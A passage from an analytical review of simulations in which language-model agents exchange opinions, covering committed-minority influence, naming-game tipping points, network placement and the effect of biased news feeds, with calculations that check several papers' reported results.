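They would also need to reverse the statements, because +2 always meant agreement. Without committed agents, the neutral agents drifted towards both stricter immigration policy and aggressive climate action, two positions that don't usually go together politically. Brockers and colleagues found a strong tendency to agree in Llama 3.1, and a similar tendency in Llama 3.2 could explain the drift towards both positions. It could also make any minority that says "agree" look persuasive. If the committed agents argued the same position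 by disagreeing with a negated statement, the results would show how much of the shift depends on the word "agree".

### Does language amplify a minority's influence?

Berjawi and colleagues ran the Friedkin-Johnsen model with the same numbers of neutral and committed agents. With ten committed agents, they report a shift of 0.47 for Friedkin-Johnsen and at least 1.49 for Llama. They conclude that interaction through language amplifies a minority's influence.

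The comparison depends on setting the neutral agents' retention to 0.5. He and colleagues estimated a retention of only 0.02 to 0.18, and Probine and colleagues at most 0.04, from agents whose prompts restate the starting opinion. The Llama agents' prompts don't restate it, so there is even less reason to expect strong retention from them.

Without retention, the equation becomes plain averaging. Each neutral agent reads 49 others, of whom 10 are fixed at +2 and 39 are neutral. If it adopts their average, the neutral mean $m$ changes as follows:

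$$m(t+1)=\frac{10\times 2+39\,m(t)}{49},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2-m(t+1)=\frac{39}{49}\,[2-m(t)]$$

Every round multiplies the distance to +2 by 39/49. Starting from a mean of 0, ten rounds give

$$m(10)=2\left[1-\left(\tfrac{39}{49}\right)^{10}\right]\approx 1.80$$

This is more than the 1.49 that Llama agents moved on AI regulation, the best topic for the comparison because the agents hardly drifted on it without a minority. The table repeats the calculation for smaller minorities and adds a version with a retention of 0.05, a value picked to match Llama's shift with ten committed agents.

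| Committed agents | Llama, AI regulation | Plain averaging | Retention 0.05 | Retention 0.5, from the equation | Retention 0.5, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

On this topic, Llama agents moved less than plain averaging predicts, whatever the size of the minority. Two committed agents had little more than a third of the predicted effect. So the result shows amplification only relative to agents that keep close to their starting opinions. On the other three topics, the total shifts with ten committed agents exceed 1.80, but they include the drift.

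The last two columns should be identical, and they aren't. With a retention of 0.5 and a starting mean of 0, the neutral mean settles where

$$m=\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times\frac{20+39\,m}{49},\qquad m=\frac{20}{59}\approx 0.34$$

The paper reports a shift of 0.47 for the equation. It also reports a shift of −0.05 with no committed agents, although the equation can't move the mean when every agent gives equal weight to every other. It describes the equation's opinions as rising steadily over the ten rounds, but the printed equation completes 94% of its shift in the first three. The code may have run something other than the printed equation. Either version produces a much smaller shift than Llama's 1.49, but the claim that Llama agents also shift faster relies on the reported trajectories.

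Even plain averaging is an imperfect benchmark, because the Llama agents had to answer in whole categories. In the first round, a neutral agent with ten committed neighbors reads opinions that average about 0.41. If it rounded this to the nearest category, it would answer 0, as would the other neutral agents, and the mean would stay at 0. If it instead answered +1 about 41% of the time and 0 otherwise, the population would closely follow the unrounded calculation, slightly delayed by the one-category limit. Averaging can therefore predict a shift of nearly 1.80 or none, depending on how agents round.

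Other comparisons with the same equation have not shown this gap. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions in the language-model simulations and in the Friedkin-Johnsen model often followed similar paths to similar means. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) fitted the equation to small groups of agents and concluded that one very stubborn and persuasive agent can dominate a group, but that more neutral agents or more retention reduces its influence.

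### Holding the update rule fixed

Researchers can test what language adds by keeping the update rule the same and changing only whether opinions pass through text. The agents in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) make this possible. Each agent's opinion is a probability stored outside the language model. When the agent speaks, the model turns that probability into a comment. In a second call, the model scores how strongly the comment supports the claim, from 0 to 1. A formula then updates every listener's probability.

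The formula treats an opinion as a tally of evidence for and against. An undecided agent that starts with 2 for and 2 against has a probability of 0.5. If it hears a comment scored 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the "for" side and 0.1 to the "against" side, and its probability becomes 2.9/5, or 0.58. A more stubborn agent that starts with 8 on each side moves only to 8.9/17, or 0.52. Evidence from comments fades over time but the starting tally doesn't, so agents retain some of their initial opinion, as they do in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

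Akbar and colleagues had twenty agents discuss a fictional policy question, chosen so that the models would have no strong opinion on it. They varied the share of committed agents from 5% to 40% and ran the test on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On all four models, the majority's mean opinion rose smoothly as the minority grew. The formula can't produce a sudden jump, so the result is weak evidence about agents that revise their opinions freely. It does show that passing opinions through text didn't create a jump.

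Text did distort opinions in another way, by making them drift to one side. In a separate test without committed agents, all agents were highly persuadable and started at a mean of 0.50. The GPT-5.4 population stayed at 0.50, but the Claude population agreed on 0.15 and the Llama population on 0.01. The comments, or the scores given to them, leaned slightly to one side, and the error accumulated as agents passed opinions on. If a committed minority had been arguing for that side, a researcher who saw only the final opinions might have attributed the drift to the minority.

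### Moscovici's account of minority influence

Berjawi and colleagues consider their results consistent with the work of the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who argued that people without numbers, power or status can change minds by being consistent. According to Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, a minority that keeps giving the same answer appears sure of itself and unwilling to compromise. Members of the majority at first assume that it is wrong. If they can't easily explain its answer away, they start to examine the question itself, and some come to agree with the minority. They avoid saying so in front of the group, because that would make them deviants too. Moscovici called this private change conversion. In contrast, he thought that people usually go along with a majority in public without reconsidering the question.

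Serge Moscovici's best-known experiment, from 1969, put four participants in a group with two confederates, who secretly worked for the researchers. All the slides were blue, but the confederates called them green. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues report in *Minority Influence* (2016) that participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates always did, 1.25% when the confederates did so on only two thirds of the trials, and 0.25% in a control group.

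A 1976 version compared a consistent minority of two, which obtained 10.07% "green" answers, with a consistent majority of four, which obtained 40.16%. Twice as many confederates had four times the effect, so the minority's public influence was not disproportionately large for its size. But in a later private test with colors between blue and green, only the people who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group in where they divided blue from green. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves described such private conversion as more suggestive than firmly established.

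The simulation doesn't really test this theory, in which a minority persuades people by holding its position over time. A neutral agent's prompt contains the other agents' current stances but not their earlier ones, so the neutral agent can't tell an agent that has held +2 for nine rounds from one that has just moved there. The simulation also had no inconsistent minority for comparison. Every rating went into every other agent's prompt, so there were no private opinions in which conversion could appear.

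The steady growth in influence with the number of committed agents is also hard to reconcile with Moscovici's theory. Latane and Wolf (1981) explain in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* that his theory implies a minority's size should not directly affect its influence. A larger minority might even have less influence, because each member attracts less attention and needs less courage. Latane and Wolf proposed instead that minorities and majorities exert influence in the same way, and that each new source adds to the influence, but by less than the one before. In one experiment they review, participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger and rated how much they would like the person, from −100 to +100. A single description moved the rating by about 22 points, and the effect grew roughly with the square root of the number of descriptions.

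If the Llama agents followed a square-root rule, ten committed agents would have 2.2 times the effect of two. They had 6.4 times the effect when the topic was AI regulation and 3.5 times when it was vaccine mandates. But Latane and Wolf's rule describes the pressure on one person at one moment. Over ten rounds, neutral agents who move to +2 also start arguing for it, so the number of sources grows during the run. Latane and Wolf make the same objection to a 1977 experiment in which participants answered aloud, because each person who sided with the minority changed the balance for the rest.

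### Wording and stance

Berjawi and colleagues also found that the neutral agents adopted the committed agents' wording more than their position. The differences between topics offer some support for this. With ten committed agents, the neutral agents' justifications were most similar to the committed agents' on AI regulation, where the neutral agents' stances ended farthest from +2, and least similar on climate change, where they ended closest. If wording simply followed stance, the order should have been reversed. However, texts on AI regulation may resemble one another more to begin with, whatever position they take, and the runs without committed agents can't provide a baseline because they contain no committed agents' texts.

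It is also unclear which group borrows from the other. Committed agents have a fixed number, but they read everyone else's justifications and write a new one each round. If they answer the neutral agents' concerns in the neutral agents' own terms, the two groups' texts become more similar even though the neutral agents have borrowed nothing. Comparing each neutral agent's text with what the committed agents wrote in the previous round, and each committed agent's text with what the neutral agents wrote, would help to show who borrowed from whom.

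### Why minorities achieve less in other studies

Dhayalkar found that committed agents making up 10% of a population moved its mean by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation that Probine and colleagues fitted to their networks also predicts small effects. In that equation, an agent gives weight $s$ to its current stance, $q$ to its neighbors, $r$ to its starting stance and $p$ to the shared position $d$. Now suppose that a share $f$ of what each neutral agent reads comes from committed agents at position $b$. Once the neutral mean $m$ has stopped changing, it satisfies

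$$m=s\,m+q\,[f\,b+(1-f)\,m]+r\,m_0+p\,d$$

where $m_0$ is the neutral agents' starting mean. Since the four weights add up to 1, this gives

$$m=\frac{p\,d+r\,m_0+q\,f\,b}{p+r+q\,f}$$

Each influence counts in proportion to its weight, and the minority's weight is $qf$, the neighbor weight times the committed share. If $m_{\text{none}}$ is the mean without committed agents, the minority's effect is

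$$m-m_{\text{none}}=\frac{q\,f}{p+r+q\,f}\,(b-m_{\text{none}})$$

A minority moves the other agents a fixed fraction of the way from where the population would otherwise settle to the minority's own position. The fraction is 1 when nothing pulls agents toward the default stance or their starting opinions, as in the DeGroot model.

If a minority of 20% is fixed at −1, the bottom of the scale in this study, and the starting mean is 0, the predicted neutral mean falls from 0.63 to 0.62 with the weights fitted to Llama 3.1 on climate change. With those fitted to Gemma 3 on gun control, it falls from 0.40 to 0.17. These falls are 1% and 16% of the distance to −1, respectively. Across all nine combinations of model and topic, the predicted fall ranges from less than 0.01 to 0.22.

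These are mostly upper limits, because the formula leaves out the agents' slight preference for opinions like their own. For Gemma 3 on gun control, including that preference would stop the fall at about 0.23 instead of 0.17. The formula also assumes that a committed agent has the same influence as any other neighbor, but one that writes forcefully every time might have more. Probine and colleagues had no committed agents in their networks, so they did not test this assumption.

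In the simulation by Berjawi and colleagues, ten committed agents closed 75% to 94% of the distance. Closing 75% would require a neighbor weight about 14 times the combined weight of the default stance and the starting opinions. The neighbor weight is about equal to that combined weight for Gemma 3 on gun control, and about one eighteenth of it for Llama 3.1 on climate change. A difference this large probably comes more from what the agents read and what the researchers asked them to do than from the models alone.

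| | Berjawi and colleagues | Probine and colleagues | Dhayalkar's large populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent reads from others | Current stance and justification of all 49 other agents | Up to 10 earlier posts by its neighbors | One neighbor's estimate, without reasons |
| What it reads about itself | Its latest stance and justification | Its assigned starting opinion and its recent justifications | Its current estimate |
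| What it has to do | Reflect on the discussion and, if it wishes, change its stance | Justify its position with new reasons, then write a post | Give an updated estimate |
| Committed agents | 4% to 20% | None | 1% to 10% |

(Dhayalkar's large populations followed a rule fitted to such exchanges, so the last column describes the exchanges behind the rule.)

Berjawi and colleagues ask agents to reflect on the discussion, which gives them an obvious reason to respond to it. Probine and colleagues instead remind each agent of its assigned opinion, show it the arguments it has already made, and ask for new ones. They acknowledge that these reminders may have affected the weights they estimated. Their agents also read posts from any earlier point in the run, so a neighbor's old opinion can still influence an agent after the neighbor has changed its opinion.

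The labels in the first column may also matter, because an agent that sees 49 stances marked "agree", "disagree" and so on can count them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that smaller models do something like this. It tested how often a model adopts a wrong answer given by some of seven peers while the others, its allies, support the right one. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 10.4% of the time with no allies and 11.5% with two, but only 2.9% with four, when allies were the majority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it less often with each additional ally.

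If agents counted opinions and followed the larger side, the committed agents would have a bigger advantage than their share of the population suggests. The neutral agents start evenly spread over −1, 0 and +1, so with ten committed agents about 13 agents oppose the claim, 13 are undecided and 23 support it, which gives the supporters a clear lead. If all the neutral agents started at −1 instead, forty opponents would face ten supporters, and an agent that followed the larger side would stay at −1. A run with that starting point would show whether the ten agents can persuade a majority that disagrees with them.

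## Tipping points and the place of committed agents in the network

In the simulations of the previous section, each addition to the committed minority moved the other agents a little further. Populations that share a convention can respond much more abruptly. Unlike an opinion, which a person can reasonably hold alone, a convention is an arbitrary choice that works only because others make it too, such as which side of the road to drive on. Agents that try to match one another may therefore ignore a small committed minority almost completely, but all switch to its side when it is slightly larger. The smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention is called the critical mass.

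### The naming game

The usual experiment on conventions is the naming game, which Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each encounter, two randomly selected agents each choose a name from a list, for example the letters Q and M. If the choices match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximize its own points and a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

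A simple calculation shows why such a population can flip suddenly. Suppose an agent expects its next partner to use a new name with probability $x$. Choosing the new name earns $100x-50(1-x)$ points on average, and choosing the old one earns $100(1-x)-50x$. The new name is better when $x$ is above one half. An agent that judges by its last five encounters will therefore switch if at least three of those partners used the new name, which happens with probability

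$$F(x)=10x^3(1-x)^2+5x^4(1-x)+x^5$$

If a share $p$ of the agents is committed to the new name, the chance of meeting that name next time is

$$x(t+1)=p+(1-p)\,F(x(t))$$

One step here is the time an agent's memory takes to fill with new encounters. In the table, every neutral agent starts out using the old name.

| Committed agents | Neutral agents that end up using the new name | Steps until more than half of all choices are the new name |
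| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | Never |
| 16% | 8% | Never |
| 17% | 100% | 28 |
| 25% | 100% | 4 |

Each time a neutral agent switches to the new name, other agents become more likely to encounter it and switch too. This process dies out if committed agents make up less than about 16.5% of the population, but above that share it continues until nobody uses the old name.

Just above the threshold the flip is slow, so an experiment that stopped after 20 steps would record the 17% minority as a failure. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let committed agents move around the network in an agent-based model without language models (*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*). In many configurations the population always flipped eventually. A measured critical mass therefore depends on how long the experiment runs.

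### A quarter of the group, in experiments with people

The best-known estimate of the tipping point in human groups comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Participants met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to insist on a different one.

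In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants in each group switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the new name to succeed.

Centola and colleagues' own model resembles the calculation above, but its agents remember 12 encounters, which fits how the participants behaved. In large groups, the model's threshold is 24.3%. Longer memories raise the threshold because a few chance meetings with the minority are less likely to make up most of a long memory. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold for conventions in general.

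### The same game with language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models in groups of 24 agents that chose from a list of ten letters. The groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and with three of them this took no more than 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

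Some letters won far more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no memory yet picked each about half the time. M nevertheless won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. (It won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could be chance.)

The researchers traced this preference in Llama 3.1. After a match, an agent almost always repeats the name, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to the one its partner used. It treats the two letters alike until it has had two mismatches. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, chooses M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. This gives M a small lead, which grows because agents then have more successful encounters with M.

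Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge even when individual agents have none, though strictly the agents are unbiased only on their first move. The model itself responds unevenly to two mismatches, and a researcher could find this by showing that history to a single agent. It is much harder to tell from one agent which histories will occur often enough to decide the outcome.

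Critics have objected that the models may simply have learned about naming games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The original experiments partly support this argument, because groups still favored one name when the names were random six-character strings and when the researchers rewrote the rules of the game in other formats.

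To measure critical mass, the researchers filled every neutral agent's memory with one letter and then added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
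| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The range from 2% to 67% comes partly from differences between models and between letters. With Llama 3.1, a population that agrees on Q moves to M without any committed agents, while moving from M to Q takes a committed minority of 42%. The settings may also contribute to the range. The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, which probably made them easier to tip, and the 2% figure represents one agent in each of three runs.

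Claude's 21% is closest to the human result, but the two experiments defined success differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent encounters to be matches, whereas Centola and colleagues required only that more than half of the other participants switch.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint et al. studied how the outcome changes with the size of the group. Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they extracted each model's decision rule. In each encounter, both players choose between two names, which gives four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability of each name. The simulated agents in the large runs used these probabilities instead of live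 models. In the researchers' checks, the rules closely reproduced the behavior of live models.

The names were pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "straight" and "gay". As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until it won every time. A few chance matches early on can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large group they cancel out and the decision rule determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen's QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

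The word a group favors can even change with the group's size. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favor "gay". A test on one agent or a small group can therefore wrongly predict which word a large population will favor. The paper calls this "collective misalignment". Misalignment usually suggests a conflict with human values, but according to a statement on the study from City St George's, the London university where the lead researcher works, the term here means only that the group settles on something different from what individual agents prefer.

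### What a third convention changes

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions. They used rules extracted from four models, with a memory of three encounters. The critical mass depends on group size in small groups but levels off as groups grow, and they report the large-group values.

How firmly a population held to a word depended on the alternative word. In DeepSeek populations, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse change took more than 63%. A population that had agreed on "trust" switched to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could switch it back.

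Because of these differences, a third word can sometimes make a change easier. A population might move from the first word to the third and then to the second, with each step needing fewer committed agents than the direct change. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes took fewer committed agents in total than the direct one. When the researchers randomly shuffled the measured thresholds among the pairs of words, routes that took fewer agents than the direct one became more common, so the real thresholds form a fairly consistent ranking with occasional exceptions.

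Adding a third word to the agents' options, even one that nobody promoted, also raised the critical mass for some changes and lowered it for others. The best choice of third word lowered it most for the changes that were hardest with only two words. This is probably because agents sometimes try the third word, so their memories contain fewer successful matches on the established one. The third word can also win, which makes the result less predictable. This happened in 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, when the committed agents stopped promoting their word partway through.

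A threshold measured with two options may therefore be wrong for systems where agents have more than two. All the words in these tests earned the same points, though, and a convention that was better for the agents would probably be harder to displace.

### Well-connected and poorly connected positions

In all these experiments any agent could meet any other, so no position was better than another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. The agents followed rules that Flint et al. had extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, so these runs contained no live models either.

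In one network every agent was connected to every other, and in another each agent had exactly four neighbors, chosen at random. In the other two, each agent had at least four neighbors. The number of neighbors varied little in one of these, averaging 4.8. It varied widely in the other, where half of the agents had four or five neighbors and the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100.

The researchers defined critical mass as the share of committed agents that overturned the convention in half of the runs, and measured it in populations of 10,000. The table shows the median over all models and word pairs, including changes in both directions.

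| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best connected | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The numbers of committed agents differ widely, but the numbers of encounters they take part in hardly do. In these simulations, an agent with ten times as many neighbors has ten times as many encounters. The best-connected 2.5% of agents in the uneven network have 54.8 neighbors on average, compared with 8.64 for the whole population. Their share of all the places in encounters is

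$$0.025\times\frac{54.8}{8.64}\approx 0.16$$

This is the same share of connections that 16% of agents have when placed at random. The least connected 35% have about 4.1 neighbors each, so their share is 0.35 × 4.1/8.64, or about 17%. In the nearly even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions. So position seems to matter mainly because it determines how often the other agents meet a committed one.

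The critical mass varied widely between conventions, which the medians don't show. When committed agents held the best-connected positions in the uneven network, the mean critical mass was 9%, more than three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn than the typical one. Across all four networks, 27 of the cases tested required at least 95% of the population to be committed. In 15 others, the established convention collapsed with no committed agents.

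Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests on fully connected populations can overstate how robust a convention is, but the effect depends on the model. With committed agents placed at random, replacing the favored word in Phi-4 populations required 29% of agents to be committed when everyone was connected, and 13% when each agent had four neighbors. Llama 3.1 populations required 24% when everyone was connected and 31% with four neighbors. Sparser networks were consistently easier to tip in five of the eight combinations of model and direction.

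### Like-minded neighbors and small groups

Passaro and colleagues linked agents without regard to their opinions. In real networks, people often connect with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. Cau and colleagues (2026) varied homophily among 100 live agents debating whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship. At a homophily of 0, agents were linked as much as possible to the other side, and at 1 only to their own. At the start, 50%, 30% or 10% of the agents strongly agreed, and the rest strongly disagreed. No agents were committed, so those in the minority could change their minds too.

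With Llama 3.2 and a minority of 10%, the population moved towards agreement when homophily was 0. At intermediate levels of homophily it stayed mostly on the disagreeing side, and at a homophily of 1, strong disagreement remained the most common position. Gemma 3 agents hardly changed their opinions unless the prompt described their neighbors' opinions. Even with that prompt, the 10% minority grew substantially only when homophily was 0.

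Ten agents could move ninety because the network gave the ten a great deal of exposure. If every link joins one of the ten to one of the ninety, each group has half of all the link ends, whatever its size. Each of the ten then has many neighbors, and the ninety hear only from the ten. When the prompt describes this neighborhood to one of the ninety, that agent reads that all its neighbors agree with the statement, although 90% of the population disagrees.

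The minority was always the side that agreed, so a general tendency to accept positive statements may have helped it. Cau and colleagues chose this arrangement to see whether that tendency would survive when few agents held the positive view. Without runs in which the minority disagrees, we can't separate the effect of the tendency from the effect of being in the minority. They also used only one network for each combination of homophily and group size, so the ten repeated runs don't show whether another network of the same kind would give the same result.

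### When network structure matters

Dhayalkar, by contrast, found that connectivity explained none of the variation in a population's final mean opinion. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different outcomes. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely affects where a population ends up. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on all four networks, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on each network. The network had more effect on speed. One QwQ population took 12 times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbors as when every agent was connected to every other.

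In a few cases the network did affect whether agents agreed. In these runs, Llama populations never settled on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always did in the two networks where every agent had a similarly small number of neighbors. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbors before every encounter, the agents again failed to agree, so lasting contact with the same few partners evidently made agreement possible.

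The effect of exposure also depends on the task. In the naming game, agents gain by matching their partners, so a small difference in exposure can push a population over the threshold. In an opinion task with a strong default stance, the same difference might have little visible effect. The equation fitted by Probine and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose that 2.6% of agents are committed, and that moving them from random to well-connected positions raises their share of what others read from 2.6% to 16%. With the weights for Gemma 3 on gun control, the minority would move the others 14% of the way to its position instead of 2.5%. With the weights for Llama 3.1 on climate change, it would move them 0.9% instead of 0.1%. The better positions increase the minority's influence about sixfold in both cases, but in the second case its influence stays small because it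 starts so low.

A population can also tip without rewards. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes agents that came to agree on one of two meaningless options although they gained nothing by it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that an agent's probability of choosing an opinion rises along an S-shaped curve as the opinion's support in the group grows. As group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the model's own bias tended to shrink. If the pull is strong enough, either opinion can sustain itself once most agents hold it, and a committed minority could then tip the group's opinion in the same way as a convention.

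## What biased news and ranked feeds do to simulated audiences

A single committed agent influences only the agents that read its posts. A news outlet can reach a whole population at once, and a ranked feed determines whose posts each agent reads, so bias can enter before an agent has read any arguments.

### The path of a news item

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing International Attitudes*, simulated how Americans' attitudes towards China changed from 2005 to 2025. In each simulated year, a news item goes through these steps:

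1. The researchers supply the articles. They collected more than 100,000 with "China" or "Chinese" in the headline or subheading. About 77% came from The Guardian, the Financial Times and the BBC, and only 1% from The New York Times, so the supply differs from what most Americans read.
2. The agent chooses. It receives 50 random headlines without the outlets' names and picks five articles to read. The choice depends on what the language model thinks a person with that profile would read.
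3. In some runs, another language model rewrites the articles or adds a comment.
4. The agent reflects. If an article contradicts its views, it can change them, find a reason to keep them, or treat the matter as less important. It then gives a new score from −2 to +2 for each topic affected. The prompt says that it "cannot keep the same value as before", so an agent that finds nothing new in the articles still has to move.
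5. The agent remembers its opinion on each topic and its overall attitude, but not the articles.

At the end of the year, the agent rates China from 1 (very unfavorable) to 4 (very favorable).

*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) models the two weeks after an anti-immigration march in Dublin, and adds bias through its prompts and its mood formula. Every prompt describes the march, so the agents can't lose interest in it. Each day the software multiplies each agent's previous mood by 0.8, then subtracts 0.1 if there is threatening news or adds 0.04 if there isn't. Constant threatening news therefore moves the mood toward −0.1/(1 − 0.8) = −0.5, and its absence moves it toward +0.2. Threatening news has the larger effect because Reji chose those numbers, not because of how a language model responds to it.

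### Framing and selection in two decades of China coverage

Sukiennik and colleagues built about 2,000 profiles by matching X users with people of similar gender, race, party and region who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Each run used 50 of these profiles, with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the Chinese model Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared the agents' average ratings with yearly Pew Research Center polls.

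With unedited news, the agents became far more negative about China than real Americans did. GPT-4o's average error was 28.9%. The researchers then tried three changes:

- An editor model rewrote the articles as neutral accounts of events. This came second in accuracy for both language models.
- A "devil's advocate" model criticized the articles and suggested other interpretations. This worked best, with an error of 14.3% for GPT-4o and 24.9% for Qwen.
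- The software swapped the two countries, so that agents read the same stories with the United States in China's place.

The researchers conclude that slanted wording contributes only modestly to the negative attitudes. But the rewriting changed only how articles described events, so the agents still read about the same events. News about politics and the economy lowered their opinions most, while news about technology, culture and sport raised them. Changing the mix of stories might therefore have affected attitudes more than changing the tone. Researchers could test this by giving agents news mostly about trade disputes or mostly about sport, each in the original and in neutral wording.

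Sukiennik and colleagues credit the devil's advocate with making the agents reason more like people. A simpler explanation is that it countered the articles, which had made the agents too negative. The model was instructed to present a view that could offset the articles' bias, and any comment that pushed the agents in a positive direction would have improved the fit, even one that simply praised China.

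The swapped stories had opposite effects on the two language models. Qwen agents quickly became very negative, and their error rose to 51.0%, while GPT-4o agents were less negative than with the original articles. The researchers suggest that each model favors the country where its developers are based. But there was only one model per country, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. The 51.0% error means little because it compares ratings of the United States with polls about China.

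The simulated decline over the years is also weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's equation adds each year's change to the previous opinion on a topic, so news that lowered an opinion by 0.1 every year would lower it by 2 points in twenty years, even if coverage never became more hostile. Giving the agents the same articles with the years in random order would show whether the trend depends on the actual history.

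The researchers also counted how often the simulated ratings changed direction when the polls did, allowing a difference of one year either way. This test is easy to pass, because random, independent yearly ratings would match a given turning point 87% of the time with that allowance and 33% without it.

Every run included news, and the control condition used the unedited version. The study therefore compares different versions of the news and can't show how much the news itself changed the agents' opinions.

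### Major events and daily news

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) included a run without news in *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*. They simulated the 20 quarters from 2021 to 2025 with 100 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each quarter, every agent read about all the major events, such as summits and tariffs, and chose 24 of 100 news articles. Agents that responded to the same article then formed a group and read one another's responses. The full dataset has 258 events and 14,650 articles.

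The researchers removed these components in turn and measured the average error on a scale from −10 to +10.

| What the agents read | With groups | Without groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events and news | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Events only | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| News only | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Neither | 1.50 | Not reported |

The list of events improved the fit more than the articles did, possibly because the researchers compared the agents' attitudes with a Tsinghua University index of relations between China and other major powers, rather than a poll of Americans. A list of summits and sanctions is an obvious guide to how two governments are getting along, but public opinion may change differently.

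The differences in the table may also be partly due to chance. When Zhu and colleagues kept every component and increased the number of agents from 100 to 200, the error rose from 0.58 to 1.50, as high as in the run with no news. With 50 agents it was 0.98. They suggest that larger populations produce more polarized opinions, but they report only one error for each setting and no measure of how much it varies between runs.

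### One news outlet per country

*Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with a no-exposure run. Each simulated country had one news organization that argued for or against a claim in the local language. In each of 20 rounds, agents wrote posts, read five recommended posts, and voted on the claim. At least one of the five posts was always news.

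The researchers report the net shift as a share of the largest shift possible:

$$\text{normalized shift}=\frac{\text{net shift}}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the support for the promoted side without news. In India, support for the view that trade raises wages was already 0.75, so news could add at most 0.25. It added 0.032, which gives a normalized shift of 0.13.

The results varied widely. In Zimbabwe, negative news had a normalized effect of 0.51, while positive news had almost none. In Peru, both effects were about 0.05. The effect is measured as a fraction of the opinion not already on the promoted side, so if 40% had already been on that side, 0.51 would mean a shift of 0.51 × 60, or about 31 percentage points, not 51.

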